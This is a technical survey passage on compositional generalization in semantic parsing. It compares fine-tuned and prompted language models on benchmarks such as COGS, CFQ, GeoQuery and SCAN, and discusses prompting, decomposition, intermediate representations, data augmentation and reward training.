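Hosseini and colleagues didn't test fine-tuned models, but we can do the same kind of calculation with Qiu and colleagues' scores by comparing each model's accuracy on an ordinary test with its accuracy on new combinations.

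| Test | Fine-tuned T5-11B | Prompt-tuned T5-11B | Prompted PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 10% | 11% | 24% |
| CFQ, MCD | 63% | 61% | 85% |
| GeoQuery, templates | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 27% | 13% | 27% |
| GeoQuery, length | 59% | 56% | 33% |
| SMCalFlow-CS | 58% | 86% | 88% |

The ordinary tests use different questions, and for GeoQuery a somewhat larger training set, so small differences mean little. Prompted PaLM lost a clearly smaller share of its score than the fine-tuned model only on the length split. It lost a larger share on CFQ, COGS and SMCalFlow-CS. Leaving the weights unchanged did not by itself prevent losses on new combinations.

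### Prompts that cover the parts of a query

Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, chose prompt examples to cover the local structures of the program, the small groups of connected symbols that Bogin and colleagues had used to predict failures. The correct program is unknown when a question arrives, so their method starts from a guess:

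1. A T5 model, fine-tuned on the training set, drafts one or more programs for the question.
2. The method lists the local structures in these drafts, from the largest to the smallest.
3. For each structure not yet covered, it adds the training example that contains the structure and is most similar to the question. It then excludes all other examples with the same template.
4. It repeats the third step until the prompt has 24 examples.

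A simpler version chooses examples that cover the words of the question and needs no drafts. The table compares both versions with random examples and with the 24 most similar ones. Codex scores are averages over three samples of 100 test questions, and "SMCalFlow-CS, 8" means the training set had 8 combined requests.

| Test | Fine-tuned T5-large | Codex, random | Codex, most similar | Codex, covering words | Codex, covering structures |
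|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, templates | 85.9 | 49.7 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 75.4 | 42.0 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| GeoQuery, length | 36.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 35.3 | 0.3 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8 | 34.5 | 0.3 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 50.3 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| COVR, missing structures | 21.5 | 69.4 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 64.4 |

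With 32 combined requests available, choosing prompt examples that cover the expected program structures raised Codex's accuracy from 50.3% to 73.5%. With none available, this method failed completely because the fine-tuned T5 couldn't draft a combined program, so the method searched for the wrong structures. Choosing examples that cover the words in the request still gave 35.3% accuracy in that case.

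On the full SMCalFlow-CS test set, in the program notation that Qiu and colleagues used, Codex with covered structures scored 36.7%, 60.3% and 64.7% with 8, 16 and 32 combined requests. Their fine-tuned models all scored lower, and PaLM-540B scored only 4.7%, 5.0% and 11.7%. Part of the improvement comes from Codex itself, which already did much better than PaLM with the most similar examples. But the result means that small fine-tuned models no longer consistently beat large prompted ones on these tests.

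The questions that Codex got wrong were also the ones on which a fine-tuned T5 did worst, and they more often contained a local structure missing from the training set.

Levy and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 with examples in its input. When these were the most similar ones available, T5 learned a new shortcut, copying large pieces of them. It scored 90.7% on GeoQuery's ordinary split but only 54.7% on new templates, where a T5 fine-tuned without examples in its input scored 83.8%. Training with examples that covered only single symbols removed the benefit of copying and raised accuracy on new templates to 85.9%.

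### The same pattern in newer models

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) is a benchmark that distinguishes knowledge of the notation from the ability to combine parts. It consists of generated questions about DBpedia, a public database of facts from Wikipedia, along with SPARQL queries. One question asks for the parent of Malia Obama who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child. Two simpler questions together contain everything needed for its query, one asking who is married to Robinson's child and the other asking who is both Michelle Obama's spouse and Malia's parent.

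The training questions in the three datasets use at most 75%, 50% or 25% of the links in a full pattern. Even the smallest training questions contain all the building blocks. In a second version of the task, the prompt also includes up to ten simpler questions with queries that cover every part of the new question.

The table gives the best F1 score among the models and prompting methods tested. F1 is 1 if a query returns exactly the right results and 0 if it returns none of them.

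| Links in training questions | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Fine-tuned, parts supplied | Prompted, parts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Up to 50% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Up to 25% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

GPT-4o-mini gave all the best fine-tuned results. Its training scores were between 0.92 and 0.95 in the first version, so it fitted the examples it had seen, but it still failed on larger combinations. Prompted models did badly at every distance from the training questions, probably because they can't learn DBpedia's names for things from a handful of examples.

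With the parts supplied, prompted Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) did better than the fine-tuned model on two of the three datasets, and its performance dropped less when the training questions were small. The two columns show different models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Even 0.57 is a modest score when the prompt contains every part of the answer.

### Breaking the question into smaller ones

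Even when the prompt supplies the parts, the model still has to combine them in one go. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, had Codex build up to the full query in stages. A first series of prompts had it identify the question's clauses and phrases. The method then picked 4 to 35 examples covering these phrases from a pool of 1,000 training questions. Finally, Codex translated a series of increasingly complex questions, ending with the original, with its earlier answers still in the prompt.

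The intermediate questions are complete sentences, such as "What was produced by an art director". Single phrases wouldn't work, because their translation depends on the sentence. In CFQ, "art director" sometimes translates to a link between a person and a film, and sometimes to a person's profession.

This method averaged 95.0% across CFQ's three MCD splits. The best earlier system, which had an architecture designed for such tasks, scored 90.9%, and a fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 49.5%. On COGS, the method scored 99.2%.

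Decomposition accounts for only part of that. On a sample of 500 questions from the first MCD split, Codex scored 94.4% with decomposition and 80.8% with ordinary examples. PaLM-540B had scored 10.5% on the same split. Drozdov and colleagues used a different model, but they also replaced Freebase's long identifiers with readable names like `art_directed`, and for ordinary prompting they took a vote among 16 answers. The readable names improved T5-base's score by at most a point or two, but they may help a model much more when it learns the notation from a prompt.

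The researchers also did part of the compositional work by writing prompts that showed Codex how to break down CFQ and COGS sentences, so the 95.0% score measures the model combined with a procedure designed for the task.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained to write out each intermediate result could handle longer chains of operations than they had seen in training, while models trained to give only the final answer could not. Each step had to record everything the next one needed.

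In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models to find decompositions themselves. A harness is the software around a language model that determines what each call to the model contains. In their main design, the model writes code that cuts a long input into pieces and passes each piece to a fresh call. Each call gets a familiar kind of input, even if the whole task is new.

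In one study, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Its improvement on the short tasks largely carried over to the long ones when it used a harness that kept it from having to read everything at once. Much less carried over without the harness. In another test, a model that had to solve four known tasks in a row completed 55.2% of the sequences in a single thread. After further training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness, it completed 77.5%.

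Training didn't always produce useful decompositions. Rewarding a stronger Qwen model on the short tasks raised its average only from 46.1 to 48.5 on eight harder benchmarks that shared no obvious structure with those tasks. Merely telling a model to pass on the remaining tasks made it perform worse.

None of these were semantic parsing tasks, but splitting a question into simpler ones would suit some parsing errors better than others. To find the population of Utah's capital, a system could first write a query for the capital and then one for that city's population. "How many people live in utah" can't be split this way, so a fine-tuned model that associates this wording with the table of cities would make the same mistake in a new call.

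### Which of the 2022 conclusions still hold?

A later study gives some support to the flat curves for fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion parameters) artificial languages generated by small grammars. They tested whether each model gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with one error. Larger models didn't learn the languages better through fine-tuning, partly because all the models became nearly perfect with enough examples.

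Larger prompted models tended to do better, but there were exceptions. For example, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters did better than one with 12 billion. Prompted models were also much more sensitive to the symbols used in the language, and did worst with tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining. This is consistent with PaLM's difficulty with unfamiliar query notations.

Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning outperformed prompting on the language the models had learned. When they changed some of the grammar's rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change. Changing a grammar's rules is different from combining known parts in new ways, so this is only indirect evidence about overfitting to query templates.

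Larger models do generalize better in some settings. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), small models trained from scratch got steadily better at combining known relations as they grew. The flat curves in the 2022 result are for pretrained models fine-tuned on a narrow dataset.

The low scores of prompted models are more out of date. These models still depend on the right examples, as the DBpedia questions show, but they no longer have serious trouble nesting familiar functions. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, on turning phrases like "Amber's parent's friend" into formulas like `friend(parent(amber))`. With one worked example and up to five nested relations, the models averaged 95.0%. The task was far easier than CFQ because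 it had only four relations, all listed in the prompt, and the researchers ignored missing closing brackets.

Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. In-context learning often generalised more flexibly than fine-tuning, though not in every case. To improve the fine-tuned model, they had the prompted model draw inferences from the training examples and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data.

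## Which changes to the parser or its training reduce the overfitting?

SeqZero corrected a fine-tuned parser by combining its predictions with those of an untuned copy of the same model. Other researchers have changed the form of the output, how the parser assembles it, the training examples, or the training objective. Most of these changes raise accuracy on new combinations, but some require a lot of manual work, and several of the best-known gains were measured against weaker systems.

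### Writing a query closer to the question

SQL queries contain a lot that the question doesn't mention. "Show me the airlines from SFO" mentions airlines and an airport, but its query in ATIS, the dataset of flight questions, also has to use the table of flights. Slightly simplified, the query is:

```
SELECT DISTINCT airline.airline_code
FROM airline, airport, flight
WHERE airport.airport_code = "SFO"
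  AND flight.airline_code = airline.airline_code
  AND flight.from_airport = airport.airport_code
```

Herzig, Shaw and colleagues, in *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations*, train T5 to write a shorter version first:

`SELECT DISTINCT table.airline_code FROM alias WHERE table.airport_code = "SFO"`

One T5 model first writes an intermediate representation of the query, which leaves out the table names and the conditions that only link tables. A second T5 then reads the question and this representation and writes the full query.

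On CFQ, questions and queries differ mainly in repetition. "What French actor of M1 married M2 and M3?" uses "married" once, but its query has a separate condition for each spouse. The intermediate form merges the two conditions into `( ?x0 spouses ( M2 , M3 ) )`, and fixed rules expand it afterwards. The best CFQ parser also has a second T5 that rewrites the query, using the question and the first draft with the draft's names and variables masked.

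The reported gains of 14.8 points on CFQ and 15.0 to 19.4 points on the SQL template splits are improvements over the best earlier systems. The table adds the more useful comparison, with the same T5 model writing the query directly (the 3-billion-parameter T5 for CFQ and T5-base for SQL).

| Test | Best earlier system | T5, direct | T5, intermediate form |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, average of the MCD splits | 69.0 | 49.5 | 83.8 |
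| ATIS, new templates | 32.0 | 32.9 | 47.8 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 63.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Scholar, new templates | 5.0 | 18.1 | 20.0 |

The headline figures therefore understate the effect on CFQ, where the same model gains 34 points. They greatly overstate it on Scholar and on GeoQuery, where the gain is six questions out of 182.

Herzig and colleagues replaced names with placeholders such as `city_name0` in the ATIS and Scholar questions their paper prints. If they prepared GeoQuery the same way, the placeholder would identify Utah as a state. That would help explain why T5-base scored 79.7% without any intermediate form, while BART-base scored 44.5% in the SeqZero experiments.

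With the name left in, the short version of the query for Utah's population would be something like `SELECT table.population FROM alias WHERE table.state_name = "utah"`. The parser would still have to choose between `state_name` and `city_name`, so a misleading link between a wording and the city table could still cause an error. But it would choose just before writing "utah" instead of right after `SELECT`.

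Part of the gain on CFQ comes from making the test easier. The merged form shortens the average program from 161 word pieces to 104, and the share of development programs with a structure missing from training falls from 91.7% to 80.9%. Removing only the merging of conditions lowered T5-base's accuracy on the development questions from 60.8% to 38.7%.

The benefit of the intermediate forms also depends on pretraining. For a small T5 without pretrained weights, they raised accuracy by about two points on CFQ but lowered it by 12 on the SQL datasets. With the pretrained weights, they raised it by 20 points on CFQ and five on SQL. One plausible reason is that a pretrained model has already learned a good deal about the question's wording, and can use more of it when the output follows that wording closely.

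Someone has to design a new intermediate form for each query language, and Herzig and colleagues based theirs on errors they had seen in early experiments. They also compared the designs on the test sets to choose which to develop further, which biases the final scores slightly upward. On all three SQL datasets, the benefit disappeared with the largest T5, which did worse with the intermediate form than without it.

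### Building the program from spans of the question

A sequence-to-sequence parser can write any token at any point, whether or not a word in the question calls for it. Herzig and Berant (2020), in *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, tie each piece of the program to a span, a run of neighbouring words. Their parser gives every span in the question one of three kinds of label:

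- a constant from the database, such as a place or a relation
- "join", which means that the span's program combines the programs of its two parts
- an empty label, for words such as "what is the" that add nothing to the program

Take the words "New York borders". The span "New York" gets the constant `stateid('new york')`, and "borders" gets the relation `next_to_1`. The whole span gets the label "join", and a set of type rules determines that the state is the argument of the relation. The result is:

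`next_to_1(stateid('new york'))`

Further joins put this piece inside larger ones until one program covers the whole question. A search algorithm finds the tree of spans with the highest total score. The type rules reject programs that make no sense, such as one that would look up the capital of a mountain.

The training data contain programs but no trees, so for each training question the parser searches for the best-scoring tree that produces the correct program and trains on that tree as if it were the right answer.

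The parser scores each span separately, so its scores don't depend on earlier output tokens. A decoder that has often produced one relation after another can do so again even when the question doesn't mention the second, but this parser has to find a span for each relation. Misleading wording can still affect the parser, because BERT computes each span's representation from the whole question.

On five compositional splits, the span-based parser averaged 88.9%, compared with 61.0% for a parser that used the same BERT encoder but generated the program token by token. The table compares the span-based parser with BART-base by execution accuracy. CLOSURE contains generated questions about images of simple objects.

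| Test | BART-base | Span-based | Span-based, no hand-made word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random split | 87.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 67.0 | 82.2 | 65.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 19.3 | 63.6 | 41.4 |
| CLOSURE, new templates | 51.5 | 98.8 | 88.6 |

Herzig and Berant gave their span-based parser a list with up to two phrases for each constant, such as "border" and "borders" for `next_to_1`. BART had no such list, so the parser's 15-point lead on new GeoQuery templates reflects both its architecture and the hand-supplied vocabulary. Without the list, the parser did slightly worse than BART on new templates but was still twice as accurate on longer programs. The architecture looks stronger on CLOSURE, where the parser was trained on 10,000 examples and BART on 695,000.

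Later results are less favourable to the span-based parser. In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2021), it scored 76.3% on new GeoQuery templates and 56.5% on the TMCD splits, while an ordinary fine-tuned T5-base scored 84.8% and 69.2%. The span-based parser was ahead only on the length split, with 53.9% against 41.8%. These are exact-match scores on different splits, so they can't be compared directly with the table above.

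The method also doesn't suit SQL, because it assumes that each constant in the program matches one phrase in the question. A request for the minimum and maximum age of singers from France mentions age once, but the SQL query needs the column `age` twice, and the column `country` has no phrase of its own. Word order also causes problems. In a question about the state with the most people, "most" can separate two words that belong together. Herzig and Berant added a rule for this common case, but a parser that handled every such word order might be too slow to use.

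Another way to constrain the output is to have the decoder choose grammar rules instead of tokens. This guarantees a valid program, but a grammar-based parser in the same experiments still scored only 54.0% on new GeoQuery templates. The design of the rules matters more than the guarantee. In *Grammar-based Decoding for Improved Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Zheng, Chow and colleagues (2023) wrote rules that always go through a function's full list of arguments. To reserve a hotel, for example, the parser gives the hotel's name, the number of guests and the date, in turn, either a value or an explicit blank. A request with a new combination of arguments then needs no new rule.

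On a Chinese dataset of conversations with a financial assistant, this raised an LSTM parser's accuracy by more than 20 points on the splits with new combinations. The parser also beat BART and T5, which have over ten times as many parameters. However, a program generated the conversations, and people and a paraphrasing model then reworded them, so their structures may fit a grammar unusually well.

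### Recombining training examples

Data augmentation adds training examples made from parts of existing ones, without changing the parser. *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019) uses a rule called GECA. If two fragments occur in the same surroundings somewhere in the training data, either can replace the other wherever it occurs. A fragment includes both the words and the matching part of the query, so a swap changes the question and the query together.

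Suppose the training data contain "what is the capital of ohio" and "what is the area of ohio", and their queries also differ only in the column. The rule then treats "capital" and "area" as interchangeable. Swapping them often produces a sensible question, such as "what is the area of texas" from "what is the capital of texas". But the same swap in a question about the population of a state's capital can produce "what is the population of the area of the largest state", which GECA actually generated. Its query searches for a city whose name is the state's area.

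Such mistakes were rare. In a sample of 100 generated examples, Andreas judged that the question matched the program in 98. A nonsensical example may also do little damage, because the parser can still learn from it how one query nests inside another.

GECA raised the accuracy of a network without pretraining from 39% to 49% on new SQL templates in GeoQuery, averaged over ten runs. It made no difference on the random split. Without using the test set, GECA happened to generate 9% of the test examples for new templates and add them to the training set, so the parser no longer had to combine anything new for those questions. On Scholar, GECA generated none of the test examples for new templates, and accuracy stayed at 3%.

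GECA mostly swaps names and single nouns. The *SUBS* paper by Yang and colleagues exchanges larger pieces, using the kind of span tree that Herzig and Berant introduced. Two pieces are interchangeable if their programs start with the same operation. Both "largest state" and "largest city in the smallest state in the USA" start with `largest`, so the second can replace the first in "What is the population of the largest state?" The new question has this program:

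`answer(population_1(largest(city(loc_2(smallest(state(loc_2(countryid(usa)))))))))`

The swap works because FunQL uses `population_1` for both cities and states. In SQL, replacing a state with a city would also require changing the table in the outer query, which a simple swap doesn't do.

From 519 GeoQuery examples, this method made another 29,039, while GECA made 804. It raised BART-large's accuracy on new templates as follows:

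| Training examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 519 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 64% | 72% | 79% | 85% |
| BART-large with subtree substitution | 67% | 79% | 85% | 88% |

With subtree substitution, 200 labelled examples did as well as 519 without it. But these results depend on span trees that researchers annotated with the help of hand-written rules. With trees that a parser worked out by itself, BART-large's accuracy stayed at 85%, though the same trees raised an LSTM's accuracy from 58% to 72%. *Learning to Substitute Spans towards Improving Compositional Generalization* (Li, Wei and Lian, 2023) introduces a different way of choosing spans, which improved on the best earlier result for new GeoQuery templates by 1.2 points.

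More recombined data doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues used augmentation to make their training sets 2, 20 and 200 times larger. A small Transformer's accuracy on SCAN's "jump" test rose from 77% to nearly 100%, but its accuracy on new GeoQuery templates was 46%, 48% and 46%, only a little above the 42% with ordinary training.

### Sampling from a learned grammar

Qiu and colleagues go further than swapping pieces. They learn a grammar from the training set and use it to generate entirely new examples. Each rule pairs a pattern of words with a pattern of program, and the numbered gaps stand for pieces that other rules fill in. Three rules learned from GeoQuery are:

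| Words | Program |
|---|---|
| what [1] border [2] | `answer(intersection([1], next_to_2([2])))` |
| [1] [2] | `intersection([1], [2])` |
| that [1] runs through | `traverse_1([1])` |

These rules, together with rules for "states" and for a river called "the m0", generate "what states border states that the m0 runs through" and its program. The grammar can apply a rule inside itself, so it can also generate queries nested more deeply than the training examples.

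The learning procedure starts with one rule for each training example. It then replaces long rules with shorter ones that it can reuse, as long as the grammar still covers the whole training set. It tries to minimise the following cost, where $\alpha$ is a rule's word pattern and $\beta$ its program pattern:

$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \Big( |\alpha| + |\beta| - k_\alpha \ln \hat{p}(\alpha \mid \beta) - k_\beta \ln \hat{p}(\beta \mid \alpha) \Big)$$

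The first two terms measure the length of the rule. In the last term, $\hat{p}(\beta \mid \alpha)$ is the share of training examples with the word pattern that also contain the program pattern. If all of them do, the share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the term adds no penalty. If only half do, the penalty is $k_\beta \ln 2$, or about 11 for GeoQuery, where $k_\beta = 16$. The remaining term does the same for the share of examples with the program pattern that also contain the word pattern.

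This objective favors rules that many examples share, but it can't filter out a spurious correlation that has no exceptions in the training data. For SQL output, a rule linking "how many people live in" to the table of cities would add no penalty under the objective's last term, and examples generated with that rule would repeat the error.

Qiu and colleagues sampled 100,000 examples from each grammar and fine-tuned T5-base on a roughly equal mix of real and generated data. The table shows exact-match percentages. The GeoQuery template and TMCD scores are averages over three splits.

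| Test | T5 | T5 with GECA | T5 with grammar samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, ordinary split | 92.9 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 84.8 | 82.8 | 89.3 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 69.2 | 66.5 | 74.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 41.8 | 45.8 | 67.8 |
| SCAN, length | 14.4 | 10.5 | 99.2 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8 combined requests | 34.7 | not tested | 51.6 |

GECA, which had helped a network without pretraining, made T5 slightly worse on new GeoQuery templates. The grammar samples helped on every test in the table. Their gain on new templates was larger than the variation between runs, which was below one point on each template split.

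Accuracy also improved on requests the grammar can't handle. On SMCalFlow-CS with 8 combined requests in the training set, the grammar covered only 6.6% of the combined test requests, but T5's accuracy on the rest rose from 33.4% to 50.1%. So T5 learned something from the generated examples that it could apply to other requests, rather than just memorizing the new templates.

The sampling method also affected accuracy. Qiu and colleagues normally gave each rule the probability it had in the training data, but for SMCalFlow-CS this produced only about 1,100 combined requests among the 100,000 samples. Giving all rules equal probability produced almost 18,000. With 8 combined requests in the training data, the change raised accuracy from 51.6% to 63.1%. On the SCAN length test, equal probabilities did much worse than the training-data probabilities, at 42.0%.

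The grammar also covered CFQ poorly. The query for "edited M1 and M2" must repeat the editing relation for each item, but the grammar's rules can't copy a relation across a list. Merging repeated conditions, as in Herzig and colleagues' intermediate form, removes that obstacle, so the two methods could complement each other.

### Changing fewer weights

A model trained on few examples may also overfit less if fewer of its weights can change. Prompt tuning is an extreme case, and it did better than fine-tuning on several tests with the largest T5. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), full fine-tuning on a small set of text transformations failed even on the kinds of transformation in the training data. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, did much better while training 0.52% as many parameters. Showing the model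 the intermediate results of nested transformations helped only slightly with new combinations.

### Rewarding whole answers

Most of these methods still train the parser to predict the reference output one token at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) instead rewards the parser based on the complete program it writes. Fu and Liu used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two open models much larger than BART.

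Reward training from scratch was unstable, so they first fine-tuned each model on the reference programs in the usual way. They then switched to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to a training question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Each answer gets a reward.
3. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

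If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the eight rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the strength of the update depends on

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

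Fu and Liu tried two rewards. The binary reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The composite reward gives partial credit by adding two scores:

- The primitive score is the share of the correct answer's building blocks that appear anywhere in the prediction. It has a weight of 0.1.
- The composition score replaces each building block with a variable and measures how many positions match. It has a weight of 0.2.

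For "jump twice and turn left", the correct answer is `JUMP JUMP LTURN`, with the pattern $x_1 x_1 x_2$. The wrong answer `JUMP LTURN LTURN` contains both actions, so its primitive score is 1. Its pattern, $x_1 x_2 x_2$, matches the correct one in two of three positions. The composite reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.23, compared with 0.3 for the correct answer.

Neither part of the composite reward checks which action goes where. `LTURN LTURN JUMP` therefore also gets the full 0.3, because it contains both actions and has the right pattern, even though it turns twice and jumps once.

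The table gives exact match in percent, averaged over three runs. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on the reference programs.

| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.36 | 52.48 | 52.07 | 73.65 | 75.27 | 77.90 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.21 | 45.92 | 46.17 | 28.21 | 32.14 | 33.76 |
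| SCAN, length | 11.88 | 18.49 | 23.44 | 18.41 | 22.68 | 21.81 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.03 | 71.52 | 70.74 | 78.06 | 79.13 | 78.76 |
| COGS | 81.12 | 83.90 | 82.88 | 82.09 | 83.23 | 83.15 |
| CFQ, MCD1 | 91.04 | 91.35 | 92.10 | 88.52 | 89.23 | 89.16 |
| CFQ, MCD2 | 74.85 | 76.44 | 76.16 | 73.98 | 75.73 | 77.33 |
| CFQ, MCD3 | 77.42 | 81.46 | 83.44 | 73.67 | 76.54 | 75.86 |

Both rewards improved every score, but the gains on new GeoQuery templates are small. The test set has 276 questions, so three of the four gains amount to about five or six questions, and the largest to about 12. Fu and Liu do not report how much scores vary between runs, so the consistent improvement across tests is better evidence than any one GeoQuery figure. The reward-trained models also had a second phase of training, and a comparison with equally long imitation training would help separate the effect of the rewards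 from that of the extra training.

Even with reward training, these models also score below the best small parsers. The span-based parser scored 82.2% on a GeoQuery template split of the same size, though this was measured by execution accuracy, which is more lenient. On SCAN's length test, the gains were largest for outputs of 24 to 26 actions, just above the training limit of 22. All the models did worse on longer outputs.

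### Less copying, or better ranking?

Fu and Liu offer two pieces of evidence that reward training reduces overfitting to familiar structures. The first adapts the earlier trigram test of the output prior. They took both models' wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery, removed any three-token sequences that also appeared in the correct answer, and measured how common the remaining sequences were in the training programs. Those from the imitation-trained model were more common than those from the reward-trained model.

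However, the two models made their errors on different questions. Suppose the imitation-trained model gets ten questions wrong, and four of the wrong answers contain very common sequences. If reward training corrects only those four, the average falls even though the other six answers are unchanged. Comparing only the questions that both models got wrong would show whether the reward-trained model relies less on common sequences in general.

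The second piece of evidence is stronger. The researchers sampled up to ten answers per question and counted how often at least one was correct. The first-answer scores differ slightly from those in the previous table.

| Llama model | CFQ MCD3, first answer | CFQ MCD3, best of ten | SCAN length, first answer | SCAN length, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 77.90 | 83.28 | 11.02 | 23.77 |
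| Binary reward | 81.57 | 83.42 | 18.57 | 23.81 |
| Composite reward | 83.42 | 83.61 | 23.85 | 24.39 |

On CFQ, the composite reward raised accuracy by 5.5 points on the first answer but by only 0.3 points on the best of ten. The imitation-trained model could already produce most of the newly correct first answers, but often ranked a wrong program higher. Reward training mainly moved the correct program to the top. It also made the answers less varied, so nine more attempts added almost nothing.

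Qu (2026) in *Primitives and Paths* calls this pattern amplification and contrasts it with cases where a model has the separate skills but almost never produces a complete solution. Researchers disagree about whether reward training can help in those cases. Yue and colleagues found that models without reward training often catch up with reward-trained ones when both get many attempts. Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions separately and found that reward training could teach it to apply one to the output of the other.

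In experiments with three small models, Qu found that a model could carry out each step reliably and still fail to improve if it never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of ordinary training on complete solutions, reward training brought large gains.

For a parser, this suggests that rewards are most useful when a handful of attempts already includes the right query. The fine-tuned T5 that scored 0% on SMCalFlow-CS with no combined requests in its training data would probably need some combined examples, from annotators or a grammar, before reward training. Ten attempts are also too few to show whether reward training enabled the model to produce rarer programs, since a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples would almost never appear among ten.

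## When does a benchmark score mislead?

A low benchmark score may come from the training procedure rather than an inability to recombine parts. In *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021), Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a small Transformer's score on COGS from 35% to 81%, mainly by changing ordinary training settings. Their network had no pretraining and no special mechanism for recombining parts. Fu and Liu's reward training later raised Llama's score on COGS by two to three points. A high score can also mislead, for instance if the model has already seen in pretraining the combinations that the benchmark treats as new.

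### Stopping the training too soon

Kim and Linzen trained their models on COGS with early stopping, a common guard against overfitting. They checked each model every 500 steps on held-out examples from the training distribution and stopped training when several checks in a row showed no improvement. Accuracy on these examples soon reaches nearly 100%, while accuracy on new combinations is still rising. When Csordás and colleagues changed only the early stopping in the original code, switching it off, the score rose from 35% to 65%. With early stopping on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered the score from 35% to 2.5%.

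Other settings had effects that didn't show up on the ordinary test. A Transformer adds a vector for each word to a vector for its position, and programmers scale the two differently. On COGS, models using three different scaling schemes all scored 100% on familiar combinations, but 78%, 62% and 80% on new ones.

On SCAN's length test, representing the distances between words instead of their absolute positions raised one network's accuracy on longer outputs from 21% to 100% when training outputs had up to 26 actions. The same network reached only 20% under the original limit of 22 actions. Most test commands under that limit also contain combinations missing from training, so length is only part of what makes them hard.

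Better settings didn't remove every failure. *ReCOGS* shows that the 81% score on COGS combines 95% on the lexical cases with 0% on each of the three structural ones. On CFQ's MCD splits, better settings raised the average only from 19% to 20%.

These results make it hard to choose a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training. Tuning on a random split, as Keysers and colleagues recommend, gives no basis for choosing if every checkpoint scores 100% there. Csordás and colleagues propose a separate development set of new combinations, with a test set that is harder or comes from other data. COGS had no such development set, so they studied tuning choices on the test questions themselves, and their 81% score may be slightly too high.

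Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss can be a mistake. On CFQ and COGS, loss and accuracy on new combinations sometimes rose together, because loss increased more on the examples the model got wrong than it fell on those it got right.

### Three verbs are not many

In SCAN's "jump" test, the training set has only three other verbs that behave like "jump". *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) added verbs that follow the same grammar, such as "swim" and "clap", and removed other examples to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still appeared only by itself. As the number of verbs increased, small Transformers and LSTMs without pretraining went from almost no correct answers to nearly perfect scores. With 100 ordinary verbs and ten held-out ones, the best Transformer scored 94.5%.

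A training set of 2,000 examples could be enough if it had many verbs and each verb appeared in several longer commands. The networks struggled when a tenth of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, another 30% in ten each, and the rest in only one.

Patel and colleagues found a possible reason in the networks' word vectors. When training included more verbs, the vector for "jump" ended up closer to the vectors for the other verbs, which makes the network more likely to treat them all alike. The original test therefore measures what a network learns from three verbs, which is much narrower than its general ability to recombine words.

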